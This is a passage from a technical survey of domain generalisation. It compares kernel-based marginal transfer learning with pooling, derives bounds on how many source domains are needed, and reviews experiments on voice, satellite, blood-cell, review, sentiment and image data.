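Szabó and colleagues' conditions rule out the kernel that functional regression uses, although they allow labels in any separable Hilbert space. That includes the space of square-integrable functions on the input space, so the label y_i could be f_i, the regression function of domain i. When labels are functions, K(m, m′) is an operator on those functions, and K(m, m) must have a finite trace (the sum of its eigenvalues). Functional regression runs the same ridge regression separately at every x, which is equivalent to using a numerical kernel on embeddings multiplied by the identity operator. On an infinite-dimensional space, the identity has infinitely many eigenvalues equal to 1, so its trace is infinite.

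Replacing the identity with the integral operator of a bounded kernel k_X on inputs makes the trace finite. The resulting space contains the same functions of (m_P, x) as that of the product kernel used in marginal transfer learning. In this respect, the theorem suits marginal transfer better than functional regression.

Mollenhauer and colleagues don't need a finite trace. They study the model Y = GX + ε, where X and Y are elements of Hilbert spaces and the noise has mean zero at each value of X. They conclude that when the input is infinite-dimensional, predicting a function is no harder than predicting a number, and their rates match those for numerical outputs under comparable assumptions. Their model also covers kernel regression with function-valued outputs. In that case X is the kernel function K(·, m), so an operator that is linear in X can be nonlinear in m.

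Their rates need two assumptions about the operator. It must be Hilbert–Schmidt, which for operators between square-integrable functions means that it has a square-integrable slope function β(x, u). It must also satisfy a source condition,

G = G̃·C^ν,

where C is the covariance operator of the inputs, ν is positive and G̃ is a Hilbert–Schmidt operator of bounded norm. If the inputs have average squared size 1/j² in direction j and ν = 1/2, the response of G to direction 100 is one hundredth that of G̃. For embeddings, this means that the regression function must depend only weakly on features of the marginal that hardly vary between domains. Without a source condition, convergence can be arbitrarily slow. According to Mollenhauer and colleagues, work from 2024 by Li and colleagues and by Meunier and colleagues on kernel regression with vector-valued outputs uses equivalent conditions.

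The error in these results is the Hilbert–Schmidt norm of (Ĝ − G)C^s, with s between 0 and 1/2. Setting s = 0 gives the error in recovering the operator, and s = 1/2 gives the prediction error, which is the only one that matters for domain generalisation.

Suppose no linear operator is exactly right. Let d² be the expected squared distance between the predictions of Ĝ and those of the best linear operator. Mollenhauer and colleagues bound the excess risk of Ĝ relative to this operator by d² + 2Md, where M measures how far the truth is from linear. But the residual of the best linear operator is uncorrelated with the input, so the excess risk is exactly d² and the term 2Md is unnecessary. This is useful for the operator G_n suggested earlier, the best linear predictor of f̂ from m̂, because the true relation between f̂ and m̂ need not be linear.

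Functional regression applies one penalty λ to every part of the output. *Minimax Optimal Kernel Operator Learning via Multilevel Training* (Jin and colleagues, 2022), which Holzleitner and colleagues cite for relaxing B3, uses a separate penalty λ_j for each output direction j. Its proof describes the operator's smoothness with two exponents, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. Such a method could penalise the fine details of a regression function more heavily than its overall shape.

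Theorem 6 is based on the analysis by Tong, Hu and Ng, with a slope function from an RKHS and an error measured by the squared difference between predictions. Holzleitner and colleagues treat the input functions as exact when they apply this analysis. Mollenhauer and colleagues also assume exact input-output pairs, and the embedding error generally violates their condition on the noise, as shown earlier.

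### Polynomials in the marginal

A linear operator cannot represent label shift exactly, and polynomial functional regression offers a way to reduce the resulting error. *Multiparameter regularization and aggregation in the context of polynomial functional regression* (2024) sets out the model. For an embedding m, a polynomial of order 2 has the form

U(m) = u₀ + ∫ u₁(s) m(s) ds + ∬ u₂(s, t) m(s) m(t) ds dt.

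The double integral is an average over pairs of independent inputs from the domain, so it can represent quantities such as the variance.

In the earlier label-shift example, a linear operator that was correct at x = 2 for class shares of 10 and 40 per cent was off by 0.07 at 25 per cent. A quadratic in the share π can be correct at all three shares, and its error at 17.5 per cent is 0.01, against 0.06 for the linear operator. In this example π is a linear function of the embedding, so a polynomial of order 2 in the embedding can represent the quadratic.

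Holzleitner and Pereverzyev prove a finite-sample bound for polynomial regression that extends earlier results for the linear case. However, their model outputs a single number and takes the input function itself, not an estimate from a sample. Using estimated embeddings would introduce a new bias because both factors of m̂(s)m̂(t) contain the same sampling errors, so the expected product differs from m(s)m(t) by a term of order 1/n. Averaging only over pairs of different sample points would remove this bias, but the attenuation bias from the regression would remain.

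### A fixed operator with new inputs

Covariate shift can also occur in functional regression. The input functions then follow one distribution in training and another in later use, while the relation between input and output functions stays the same. One remedy is to weight the training pairs. If one type of input makes up 20 per cent of the training pairs but 80 per cent of later cases, its pairs get a weight of 4 and all others get 0.25.

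Covariate shift is a narrower problem than domain generalisation because the relation to be learned never changes. If each input function describes a single case, such as one patient's temperature curve, covariate shift excludes the differences in conditional distributions that domain generalisation allows. If each input function is the embedding of a domain, reweighting would help with target domains from a different meta-distribution, provided that the same operator applies to them. In either case, reweighting does not correct the sampling error in an embedding.

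### The step that remains to be proved

The table compares these results with Theorem 6. Rates refer to squared prediction error, and N is the number of training pairs.

| Result | Input | Output | Class of functions or operators | Sampling error in the input | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szabó and colleagues | Sampled distribution | Number, or function if the kernel has finite trace | RKHS on embeddings | Bounded, with n up to order N^(p(c+1)/(pc+1))·log N | N^(−pc/(pc+1)) |
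| Bachoc and colleagues | Sampled distribution | Number | RKHS of a Gaussian kernel on embeddings | Bounded, with a smaller n | N^(−pc/(pc+1)) |
| Mollenhauer and colleagues | Exact function | Function | Hilbert–Schmidt, with a source condition | Not included | Same as for numbers |
| Holzleitner and Pereverzyev | Exact function | Number | Polynomials | Not included | Finite-sample bound |
| Holzleitner and colleagues, Theorem 6 | Sampled distribution | Estimated function | Linear, with slope in an RKHS | Treated as output noise | N^(−1/(1+c₆)) |

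Deriving a domain-generalisation theorem from the work of Szabó and colleagues requires bounding the effect of using the estimate f̂_i as the label instead of f_i. This is difficult because f̂_i and m̂_i come from the same n points, so their errors are related.

If B1 holds, this step looks manageable for kernels with finite trace. The predictions of ridge regression are linear in the labels, so replacing f_i with f̂_i changes them by whatever the regression would fit to the errors f̂_i − f_i. At the training embeddings, the mean square of the fitted values is never larger than that of the errors themselves. Under the conditions that Szabó and colleagues already place on N, n and λ, the same should hold for new domains up to a constant factor. The excess risk would then rise by at most a constant times

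(1/N) Σ_i ‖f̂_i − f_i‖².

Lemma 2 of the preprint by Holzleitner and colleagues bounds the expectation of this average by a term of order n^(−1/(1+c₃)). The argument does not require the errors to be independent of m̂_i or to average to zero. A complete proof based on this argument would make B2, B3 and B4 unnecessary.

B1 is harder to remove. A proof without it would have to show that values extrapolated from some domains do not make the prediction inaccurate on the target's inputs.

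Marginal transfer learning avoids this problem because it compares predictions with labels only at each domain's own inputs. Proving a rate for it under squared loss would require extending the bound of Caponnetto and De Vito from N independent observations to N independent groups of n observations. This seems feasible because their bound uses averages of N independent terms, and the average over one domain's points can serve as one term. The argument of Szabó and colleagues for estimated embeddings should then carry over with few changes. Marginal transfer learning would have an excess-risk rate of N^(−pc/(pc+1)) if the best rule lies in the RKHS of the product kernel and satisfies the smoothness condition with exponent c, and if n grows fast enough with N.

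## How many source domains are needed, and what if the new domain comes from elsewhere?

The bounds for both kernel methods shrink only if the number of source domains N grows. Lower bounds show that, in general, no algorithm can make up for having few domains by using a great deal of data from each.

### Why more data per domain cannot replace domains

Suppose that each domain contains a single case, so all n pairs drawn from it are copies of the same (x, y). The copies add no information, so N domains with a million pairs each are only as informative as N ordinary training examples. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues, 2022) uses such domains to bound the minimax excess risk from below. This is the best algorithm's excess risk on the problem that is hardest for it, measured against the best rule in a fixed class F of functions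 of x. Whatever n is, the minimax excess risk with N domains is at least that of ordinary learning with N examples, which is of order 1/√N for typical classes. Giving the predictor the domain's marginal distribution of x would not help, because in a single-case domain it reveals only x, which the predictor already has.

A less extreme example appears in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2024), where the learner has unlimited data from every source domain. Each of m possible inputs has its own biased coin, flipped once per domain to set the input's label there. The learner must find each input's most common label across domains. A large sample from one domain reveals only one flip of each coin, which is little evidence of how it usually falls. When the coins are nearly fair, the excess error of any algorithm is at least of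 order √((m − 1)/N), where N is the number of source domains.

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment with coloured digits. The shape of a digit predicts the label correctly 75 per cent of the time. Its colour agrees with the label at a rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each domain. In the test domain the colour is uninformative, so the best possible accuracy is 75 per cent. Pooling reached 67.0 per cent with 4 source domains, 72.3 per cent with 10 and 74.4 per cent with 192. With 4 domains, the average rate of agreement has a standard deviation of 0.14 around one half, so colour often looks useful in the pooled data. With 192 domains, the standard deviation falls to 0.02. The seven data sets in DomainBed, a common collection of image benchmarks, have only three to six domains each.

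Gouk and colleagues also prove an upper bound for pooling under covariate shift. The rule in F with the smallest training error has an expected excess risk of at most order 1/√(Nn) + 1/√N, which matches the order of their lower bound. If the complexity of F is exactly proportional to one over the square root of the sample size, the two bounds differ by a factor of about ten. So no other method can beat pooling by more than a constant factor on all covariate-shift problems.

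The high-probability version of this bound is wrong in the 2024 revision, because its confidence term shrinks like 1/√(Nn). If F contains a single rule that is always right in half of the domains and always wrong in the rest, the complexity terms are zero. With N = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound then puts the risk at most 0.007 above the training error. The true risk is one half, and the training error is the share of the 100 sampled domains where the rule is wrong, which falls more than 0.007 below one half in 46 per cent of cases. The first version of the preprint, *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022), had a further term in 1/√N that allows for this variation. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) repeats the bound without that term.

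Fewer domains are needed if there is a limit on how much they can differ. If any rule's expected loss differs by at most σ between two domains, Gouk and colleagues bound the excess risk of pooling by a term of order 1/√(Nn) plus σ, so a few similar domains are enough for an excess near σ. If instead no case is more than ρ times as likely in one domain as in another, a rule with error rate e in one domain has an error rate of at most ρe in any other. Their bound then becomes a term of order ρ/√(Nn) plus (ρ − 1) times the training error. If the training error is zero, data from a single domain can be enough. If it is 10 per cent and ρ = 2, the second term stays at 0.1 regardless of sample size.

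All three results assume covariate shift, so they do not apply to problems such as the rotated ellipses.

At the other extreme, a learner might have many domains but very little data from each. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) gives conditions under which the sample size needed per domain falls linearly as N rises, but never below a certain minimum, even with infinitely many domains. Not every method has such a minimum, since pooling can learn from a single labelled pair per domain.

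### Why no rate holds for every meta-distribution

Even the rate 1/√N depends on limiting the rules in F. Suppose there are M equally likely domains with different marginals, and one coin toss per domain decides the label of all its inputs. The marginal determines the label, so the best rule makes no errors. After N source domains, the probability that the target is unseen is (1 − 1/M)^N. On an unseen target, any prediction is wrong half the time, averaged over the coin tosses. With M = 100N, the average error is about 0.495. So for every algorithm and every N, some meta-distribution gives an average error at least this large.

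The lower bound of Wang, Wu and Zhang has the same consequence. If the number of inputs m is proportional to N, and the classifiers can still label them in every possible way, √((m − 1)/N) does not shrink as N grows.

Learning can also be slow when the meta-distribution stays fixed while the number of source domains, N, grows. Suppose there are infinitely many domains, and the probability of the j-th is proportional to 1/(j·ln²(j + 1)). The total probability of the domains the learner has not seen then falls only like 1/ln N, so halving it requires roughly squaring N, for example from a thousand to a million.

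Smoothness lets the learner apply what it learned from one marginal to similar ones, but it helps less when marginals can vary in more ways. Suppose k parameters between 0 and 1 describe each marginal, and a prediction is reliable only if some source domain lies within 0.1 of the target in every parameter. Covering all targets then takes at least 5 domains when k = 1, 3,125 when k = 5 and almost 10 million when k = 10. Distributions in general have infinitely many parameters, so continuity alone does not give a useful rate. The kernel results obtain a rate that is a power of N by also assuming that the best rule lies in a particular RKHS or satisfies a source condition.

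### The domain shattering dimension

The number of domains needed also depends on what counts as success. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, fix a tolerable error τ and ask for a classifier h that exceeds it in at most a share γ of domains:

Pr_{P∼μ}[ err_P(h) > τ ] ≤ γ.

The classifier takes only x as input and comes from a given class H. The only assumption about how the domains are related is that some classifier in H has an error of at most τ − α in almost every domain, where α > 0 is a margin.

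Each source domain now acts as one test that a classifier passes or fails. Suppose first that H has M members and the learner knows their exact errors in each source domain. A classifier that fails in more than a share γ of all domains passes all N tests with probability at most (1 − γ)^N. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that passes all N tests fails in at most a share ln(M/δ)/N of all domains. For 1,000 classifiers, 100 source domains and δ = 0.05, this share is about 10 per cent. It falls like 1/N instead of 1/√N because at least one classifier passes in every domain.

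An infinite class H needs a different count, the domain shattering dimension. A set S of domains is α-shattered at τ if, for every subset E of S, some classifier in H has error below τ − α in every domain of E and above τ in every other domain of S. The dimension is the size of the largest such set.

For example, let H contain the classifiers that predict 1 when x is at least some threshold and 0 otherwise. In domain A, x is 2 with probability 0.2, and the label is then 1. Otherwise x is 0, and the label is 1 with probability 0.25. In domain B, x is 1 with probability 0.2 and 3 with probability 0.2, and is otherwise 0. The label is 1 when x is 1, and 0 otherwise.

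| Threshold | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

With τ = 0.35 and α = 0.1, an error of 0.2 passes and an error of 0.4 fails. All four combinations of passing and failing in domains A and B occur, so the class shatters the two domains, and passing in A is no evidence of passing in B.

The VC dimension, the classical measure of complexity, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. It is only 1 for thresholds, because no threshold gives label 1 to one input and 0 to a larger one. The domain shattering dimension can be larger, but the margin limits it. As the threshold moves up the line, the changes in a domain's error add up to at most 1, so the error can cross a gap of width α at most 1/α times. Shattering k domains takes 2^k thresholds, each succeeding on a different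 subset of the domains, so at least one domain's error must cross the gap between each threshold and the next. Hence 2^k − 1 ≤ k/α, which allows at most 5 domains for α = 0.1 and 9 for α = 0.01.

Dwork and colleagues prove the general version, that a class of VC dimension v has a domain shattering dimension at most of order v·log(1/α). Some classes reach this order. Finitely many domains are therefore enough to meet their goal for any class with a finite VC dimension. The domain shattering dimension can also be much smaller than v. For example, it is at most 3 if there are three typical domains and every other domain is close to one of them, meaning that each classifier's error differs by at most α/2 between the two.

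Their algorithm picks the classifier whose largest error over the source domains is smallest. Let d be the domain shattering dimension. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of domains in which the chosen classifier exceeds τ is at most of order

(d·log²N + log(1/δ))/N.

This requires estimating every classifier's error in each source domain to within some ε, and the best classifier's error must then be at most τ − α − 2ε. About (v + log(N/δ))/ε² labelled cases per domain are enough for these estimates.

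Pooling can miss this goal. Suppose one classifier has an error of 0.3 in every domain, while another has no errors in half of the domains and an error of 0.5 in the rest. Pooling selects the second because its average error is only 0.25, even though its error exceeds τ = 0.35 in half of the domains.

Their lower bound shows that no algorithm can guarantee a share below order (d + log(1/δ))/N. The proof gives each of the d shattered domains a twin with reversed labels, mixed with cases that every classifier in H gets right. A coin toss determines which domain in each pair can occur. No classifier does well on both twins, so the learner has to guess for each pair it has not seen. If these domains have a total probability of 4γ, the N source domains include on average at most 4γN of them, so the learner needs at least d/(16γ) source domains. When the dimension is infinite, no finite number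 of domains is enough.

The two bounds do not quite match. The lower bound applies to a stricter threshold than τ. In the example with τ = 0.35 and α = 0.1, that threshold is just below 0.278. The lower bound also applies to a family of domains enlarged to include the twins, and the task can be much easier without them.

### How these results differ from the kernel setting

Gouk and colleagues and Dwork and colleagues both study predictors that take only x as input, whereas the kernel methods also use the marginal. Gouk and colleagues average the error over domains, as the kernel bounds do, but compare it with the error of the best function of x in F. Dwork and colleagues count the domains where the error is too high, and their standard is a classifier that does reasonably well on every domain.

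Such a classifier may not exist. In the earlier example with the numbers 1 to 4 and four domains, every function of x has an error of at least one half in some domain, so no useful τ is available, yet a rule that uses the marginal makes no errors. Dwork and colleagues describe their result as strengthening the 2011 work of Blanchard and colleagues, because it covers all unseen patients instead of their average. But it only limits the share of badly served patients to γ, and its predictor does not use the marginal.

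Dwork and colleagues leave open whether unlabelled target data could reduce the number of source domains needed below the domain shattering dimension. Their upper bound allows inputs of any kind, so it also covers rules that take the pair (P_X, x) as input, if the marginals are known exactly. But domains with different marginals then have no inputs in common, so the dimension can be far larger than the number of domains needed.

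### From an average to a single domain

Under squared loss, the excess risk is the average over μ of q(P), the expected squared distance in domain P between the learned rule and the best rule that uses the marginal. Markov's inequality applies to this average as it did to the risk. If the excess risk is 0.01, at most 10 per cent of domains can have q(P) of 0.1 or more. The bound does not identify those domains, and they could all be of one kind, such as children's hospitals.

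Markov's inequality can fail when applied to the excess loss in each domain, because it requires a quantity that is never negative and the excess can be negative. In the earlier example, all domains have the same marginal, half have output 1 and half have output −1, and the best rule predicts 0, with a squared error of 1. A rule that predicts 0.1 has an error of 0.81 in the first half and 1.21 in the second. Its excess is therefore −0.19 in the first half and 0.21 in the second, with an average of 0.01. This problem disappears if the marginal determines the conditional.

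Li and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality instead, which also takes into account how much the risk varies. With probability at least 1 − κ, the risk in a new domain is at most

r + √((1 − κ)/κ · V),

where r is the average risk and V its variance across domains. If the error rate averages 4.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, at least 90 per cent of domains have an error of at most 10.4 per cent. Markov's inequality gives only 44 per cent. But the variance is usually unknown, and Li and colleagues replace it with a bound based on the average risk. For risks between 0 and 1, the variance can be almost as large as the mean when the mean is small. If one puts the mean in its place, the result is weaker than Markov's inequality whenever the latter gives a limit below 1.

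Held-out labelled domains give a more direct answer. If a fixed rule's error is below some t in all of 59 held-out domains, then with 95 per cent confidence its error is t or more in at most 5 per cent of all domains. This assumes only that the held-out domains and the target come from μ, and nothing about kernels or smoothness.

### Quantiles and the worst domain

One can also aim for such a statement from the start. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose minimising a quantile of the risk across domains. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines the corresponding guarantee, that the risk is at most t with probability at least α over new domains, where α is now the required share of domains. Dwork and colleagues have a similar goal, but they fix the tolerable error and bound the share of failures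 instead of fixing the share and lowering the error.

The choice between average, quantile and worst domain can change which rule is best.

| Error of the rule | Average | 90% quantile | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 in every domain | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0 in half, 0.5 in half | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 in 95%, 0.9 in 5% | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Source domains drawn from μ can support a claim about a quantile, but not about the worst domain. If one domain in a thousand is of an unusual type, a sample of 100 source domains has a 90 per cent chance of including none. A guarantee for the worst domain therefore needs an assumption that connects the domains, such as the density-ratio assumption of Gouk and colleagues.

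Wang, Bai and colleagues consider unrestricted domain generalisation infeasible and use a weaker condition. They assume that all domains share one labelling function and that the density of each domain's inputs relative to the average domain has a mean square of at most some number C. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a classifier with error e on the average domain then has an error of at most √(C·e) in every domain. If C = 4, a classifier with 1 per cent error on the average domain has at most 20 per cent error in any domain.

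*Rural Readiness* (2026) studies the case where an adversary chooses the target domain instead of drawing it from μ. It proves lower bounds on sample size that hold even when a classifier that fits all the sources also fits the target.

### A target from a different meta-distribution

An archive may contain patients from large university hospitals, while the new patients come from rural clinics. The source domains then come from μ and the target from another meta-distribution, μ′. Suppose that no kind of domain is more than B times as likely under μ′ as under μ. For any quantity q(P) that is never negative,

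E_{P∼μ′}[q(P)] ≤ B · E_{P∼μ}[q(P)].

Let q(P) be the squared distance between the predictions of a learned operator and those of a fixed target operator G. If q(P) averages 0.01 under μ and B = 5, it averages at most 0.05 under μ′. The same inequality applies to the share of domains in which a classifier fails, so a classifier that fails in 2 per cent of domains under μ fails in at most 10 per cent under μ′.

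G must stay fixed. Excess risk compares the learned rule with the best rule for the current meta-distribution, which may change. Take again two domains with the same marginal and outputs 1 and −1, equally likely under μ. If the first domain has probability 0.9 under μ′, the best prediction changes from 0 to 0.8. A rule that predicts 0 has no excess risk under μ but 0.8² = 0.64 under μ′, even though B is only 1.8. This can't happen if the marginal determines the regression function, because the best rule is then the same under both meta-distributions.

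Multiplying the average error by B often overstates how large the average error under μ′ can be. The largest possible average under μ′ is the average over the worst 1/B of domains, provided that one can divide the domains finely enough. In the last row of the table above, the average error is 0.14, so B = 5 gives a limit of 0.70. But the worst fifth of domains consists of the 5 per cent with an error of 0.9 and another 15 per cent with an error of 0.1, which average 0.30. With enough held-out source domains, one can estimate this worst-case average without knowing μ′.

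If μ′ can produce domains that have probability zero under μ, no finite B exists. The error in those domains is then limited only by any bounds on the outputs and predictions, not by the source data. If both lie between −1 and 1, the squared error is at most 4, and a 5 per cent share of such domains can raise the average squared error by as much as 0.2.

*Transfer Meta-Learning* (2020) studies a change of meta-distribution in the related problem where a new task comes with labelled data. One of its bounds measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the source and target data distributions, which is the average logarithm of their density ratio under one of them. This divergence can stay modest even when a few domains become much more common, which would make B very large. But when the target distribution produces data that the source distribution cannot, the divergence from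 source to target data is infinite too.

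## Does using the input distribution beat pooling on real data?

How much a predictor gains from using the input distribution depends on the meta-distribution, which nobody knows for data such as voice recordings or blood samples, so the question needs experiments. Blanchard and colleagues compared marginal transfer learning with pooling on the rotated ellipses and three applied problems. Marginal transfer did better on all of them, though on some the difference was small. Later work with neural networks has found gains from domain information ranging from zero to 41 percentage points, though the largest gain is the least trustworthy.

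### Voices, satellites and blood cells

One of the three problems uses voice recordings from 42 people with early-stage Parkinson's disease. Each patient is a domain, with about 200 recordings made by a device at home, and the task is to predict a clinician's symptom score from each recording. Blanchard and colleagues set aside 7 patients at random for testing, trained on 10 to 35 of the others with 20 to 100 recordings each, and repeated this several times. Marginal transfer clearly beat pooling, especially with many patients and many recordings.

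Part of this advantage may come from averaging out noise across a patient's recordings. If the patient's score hardly changes between them, a predictor that uses 100 recordings would beat pooling even if the disease affected every voice in the same way. This would be an extreme case of label shift, in which the label is almost constant within each domain.

In the satellite problem, two small satellites are launched together, and ground stations receive their radio signals but cannot decode which satellite sent them. Each launch is a domain, because launches vary at random and the pattern that separates the two satellites varies with them. The data came from a detailed simulation by Sharma and Cutler, with up to 40 launches for training and 10 for testing. Marginal transfer again had a much lower error than pooling, and the gap grew with more launches and more measurements per launch.

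The blood-cell data cover 30 donors, with 18,641 to 59,411 cells each. Blanchard and his co-authors kept only the two of eight cell classes whose proportions were consistent across donors. They tested on 10 donors and trained on 5, 10, 15 or 20 others, using 32 to 16,384 cells from each. Marginal transfer had lower error than pooling in nearly all of the 40 combinations of donor and cell numbers. For a fixed number of cells per donor, its error fell as the number of training donors rose.

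Keeping only the classes with consistent proportions probably put marginal transfer at a disadvantage, because it left less label shift to detect from the marginals. The linear kernel on cells may have favoured marginal transfer, because it limited both methods to a flat boundary between the classes. Marginal transfer could tilt that boundary for each donor, while pooling had to use the same one for all donors. A pooled rule with a curved boundary might have narrowed the gap, as in the example where domain information makes up for a lack of flexibility.

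The ten test donors were also the same in every run, so repeating the training averages out the choice of source donors but not the choice of test donors. If the advantage of marginal transfer had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across donors, its average over ten donors would have a standard error of 0.32 points, however many runs there were.

### Twenty other reviews by the same person

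Zhu and colleagues compared pooling with domain-informed neural networks on three problems. In one, the domain information is an unlabelled sample of inputs, as in marginal transfer. The task is to predict an Amazon reviewer's rating, from one to five stars, from the text of the review. Each reviewer is a domain. The training data contain 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the test data 100,050 reviews by 1,334 others. The informed network takes as input each review and the text of 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings.

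Pooling predicted 72.2 per cent of the ratings correctly and the informed network 73.4 per cent. The gain is 1.2 points, and the reported uncertainty for pooling over three training runs is 1.1 points. Zhu and colleagues also report the accuracy at the tenth percentile of reviewers, which rose from 55.1 to 56.4 per cent. Test reviewers wrote 75 reviews each on average, so a reviewer at that percentile would have about one more rating predicted correctly.

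The gain is probably real, because accuracy also rose in all four further comparisons, by between 0.2 and 1.1 points. These used fixed text features from one of two pretrained networks and trained only a small classifier on top. The domain information was the average of these features over all of a reviewer's texts, a simple relative of the kernel mean embedding. A more elaborate version, in which the network learns which features to average, did about equally well.

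Using all of a reviewer's texts helped no more than using 20, so a shortage of unlabelled data is probably not why the gain is small. Perhaps reviewers rate so similarly that there is little to gain, or perhaps their writing reveals little about how their ratings differ. The networks may also have failed to learn a real connection between how reviewers write and how they rate. Training a classifier on each reviewer's own ratings would test the first explanation, since it would do much better than pooling only if reviewers rate differently.

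### A jump from 49 to 90 per cent

Zhu and colleagues report a far larger gain on the age-related sentiment data, where each annotator is a domain and rates sentences on a five-point scale. The domain information is a twelve-entry profile of the annotator, including age, income, education, politics and region of residence, rather than the input distribution. BERT, an early language model that they trained further for this task, predicted 49.1 per cent of the labels correctly from the sentence alone and 90.5 per cent when also given the profile.

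If the test annotators were new, this accuracy would mean that a dozen demographic facts almost determine which of five ratings a person gives a sentence, which is hard to believe. The accuracy would be easier to explain if the test annotators also appeared in the training data, because a profile of twelve entries can identify almost anyone. If each entry had only three values, equally common and independent of the other entries, there would be 531,441 possible profiles, and only about two pairs among the 1,481 annotators would be expected to share one. The network could then use the profile to identify each person and learn their habits from their own labels, which would be multi-task learning rather than domain generalisation.

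The paper does not state whether any annotators labelled both training and test sentences. It gives 1,481 annotators for the 59,235 training sentences and 878 for the 1,419 test sentences. For the Amazon data, by contrast, it describes the test reviewers as unseen. The sentences themselves should differ, since the training sentences come from a collection of tweets and the test sentences come from blog posts about age.

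Overlap between the annotators might not explain all of the improvement either. An earlier method by Deng and colleagues, which learns a representation of each annotator, reached between 60 and 70 per cent depending on the language model. The 90.5 per cent figure is weak evidence about new domains until somebody repeats the experiment with annotators who are certain to be new. A quick check would be to replace each person's profile with a fixed random code. If accuracy remained near 90 per cent, the network would be identifying individual annotators without needing the content of their profiles.

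A comparison on the same data also supports the theory. With fixed sentence features and a linear classifier, adding the profile raised accuracy by less than 1 point. With a small neural network instead, the gain was 23 points for one set of features and 30 for another. The linear classifier has the limit that Jiang and colleagues proved for additive models. It can represent an annotator who is more positive about everything, but not one who likes the sentences that others dislike, whether the profile describes a type of person or identifies an individual.

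### Four image styles

Zhu and colleagues chose images for their third problem for which one classifier can be best in every domain, so domain information should not help a sufficiently flexible model. The PACS data set contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, such as dogs and guitars. The informed classifier receives a short description of the style, such as "a pencil sketch". Both methods fit a linear classifier to features from a pretrained image model, training on three styles and testing on the fourth.

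The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four choices of test style. CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 are families of image models. The last column gives the gain when photographs are the test style.

| Image model | Pooling | With description | Gain | Gain on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 95.0 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| CLIP, medium | 96.7 | 96.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, large | 98.6 | 98.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
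| DINOv2, small | 87.6 | 89.0 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| DINOv2, medium | 93.8 | 94.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| DINOv2, large | 96.1 | 96.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| DINOv3, small | 91.7 | 93.3 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| DINOv3, medium | 91.3 | 94.0 | 2.7 | 11.2 |
| DINOv3, large | 95.4 | 96.2 | 0.8 | 3.5 |

As Zhu and colleagues expected, the gain vanishes for the largest CLIP model and shrinks with model size in the DINOv2 family. In the DINOv3 family, however, the medium model gains more than the small one. Nearly all of the medium model's improvement comes from photographs, and the description slightly reduces its accuracy on sketches and cartoons.

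Probably none of these classifiers learned how a style's description relates to the right labelling rule, because each saw only three descriptions in training. The description may instead help during training by accounting for differences in how common each object is in each style, which would leave the weights on the image features with less of this variation to fit.

### Why pooling is so hard to beat on images

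Such small gains are typical of image benchmarks. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) reviewed a hundred articles from a decade of research, with results for over thirty algorithms. They found that carefully tuned pooling did better on average than the best methods of the time, and that no algorithm in their DomainBed collection beat it by more than 1 per cent. Zhu and colleagues report that Teterwak and colleagues tuned pooling further in 2025 and outperformed all recent methods on the same benchmarks.

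These results are limited evidence about marginal transfer, because many of the competing methods use the domains only in training and then predict from x alone. For example, invariant risk minimisation searches for features on which one classifier is best in every source domain, and CORAL makes the features vary in similar ways across domains. No such method can have a lower average risk than the best pooled rule, since both use only x to predict.

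On the sentiment data, invariant risk minimisation, CORAL and a method that targets the group of examples with the highest error had accuracies between 48.1 and 49.1 per cent, and none beat pooling. On the Amazon data, these methods scored 70.0 to 71.1 per cent, while pooling with the same language model scored 72.0 per cent. Such methods may still help with other goals, such as reducing the error in the worst domain.

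A 2022 study by Sagawa and colleagues is more relevant to the input distribution because it tested methods that use unlabelled data. Zhu and colleagues report that such methods often failed to improve on strong pooled baselines on ten varied data sets. Having an unlabelled sample can therefore be of little use.

### Weighting the source classifiers

Jiang and colleagues report larger gains from unlabelled target inputs. Their method, LADDER, weights each source classifier by how closely its domain's style features match the target's. They also ran a version with equal weights, which ignores the target, so comparing the two separates the benefit of using the target's inputs from the benefit of averaging many classifiers.

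One data set contains satellite images showing 62 kinds of land use, and its source domains are 11 different years. The other contains pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, with 182 classes of animal and 64 source locations. The table also includes ARM-CML, a neural-network method related to marginal transfer that gives the network a learned average of the target's inputs. Macro F1 gives rare and common species equal weight. All figures are in per cent.

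| Method | Land use, accuracy | Wildlife, accuracy | Wildlife, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 46.7 | 42.3 | 11.2 |
| ARM-CML | 47.9 | 54.1 | 14.7 |
| LADDER, equal weights | 49.7 | 44.4 | 4.5 |
| LADDER, weights from the target | 50.2 | 61.7 | 11.6 |

On the satellite images, LADDER beats pooling by 3.5 points. With equal weights it still beats pooling by 3.0 points, so using the target's inputs adds only half a point. Most of the improvement must come from how LADDER builds and combines its classifiers.

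On the wildlife pictures, weights based on the target give accuracy 17 points higher than equal weights, so the input distribution clearly matters here. Yet LADDER barely improves on the macro F1 of pooling. This would happen if the weights mainly carry information about which species are common near a camera, which one would expect the input distribution to reveal under label shift. Such information improves accuracy on common animals without making rare ones easier to recognise. ARM-CML improves both accuracy and macro F1, so the benefit is not always confined to common species.

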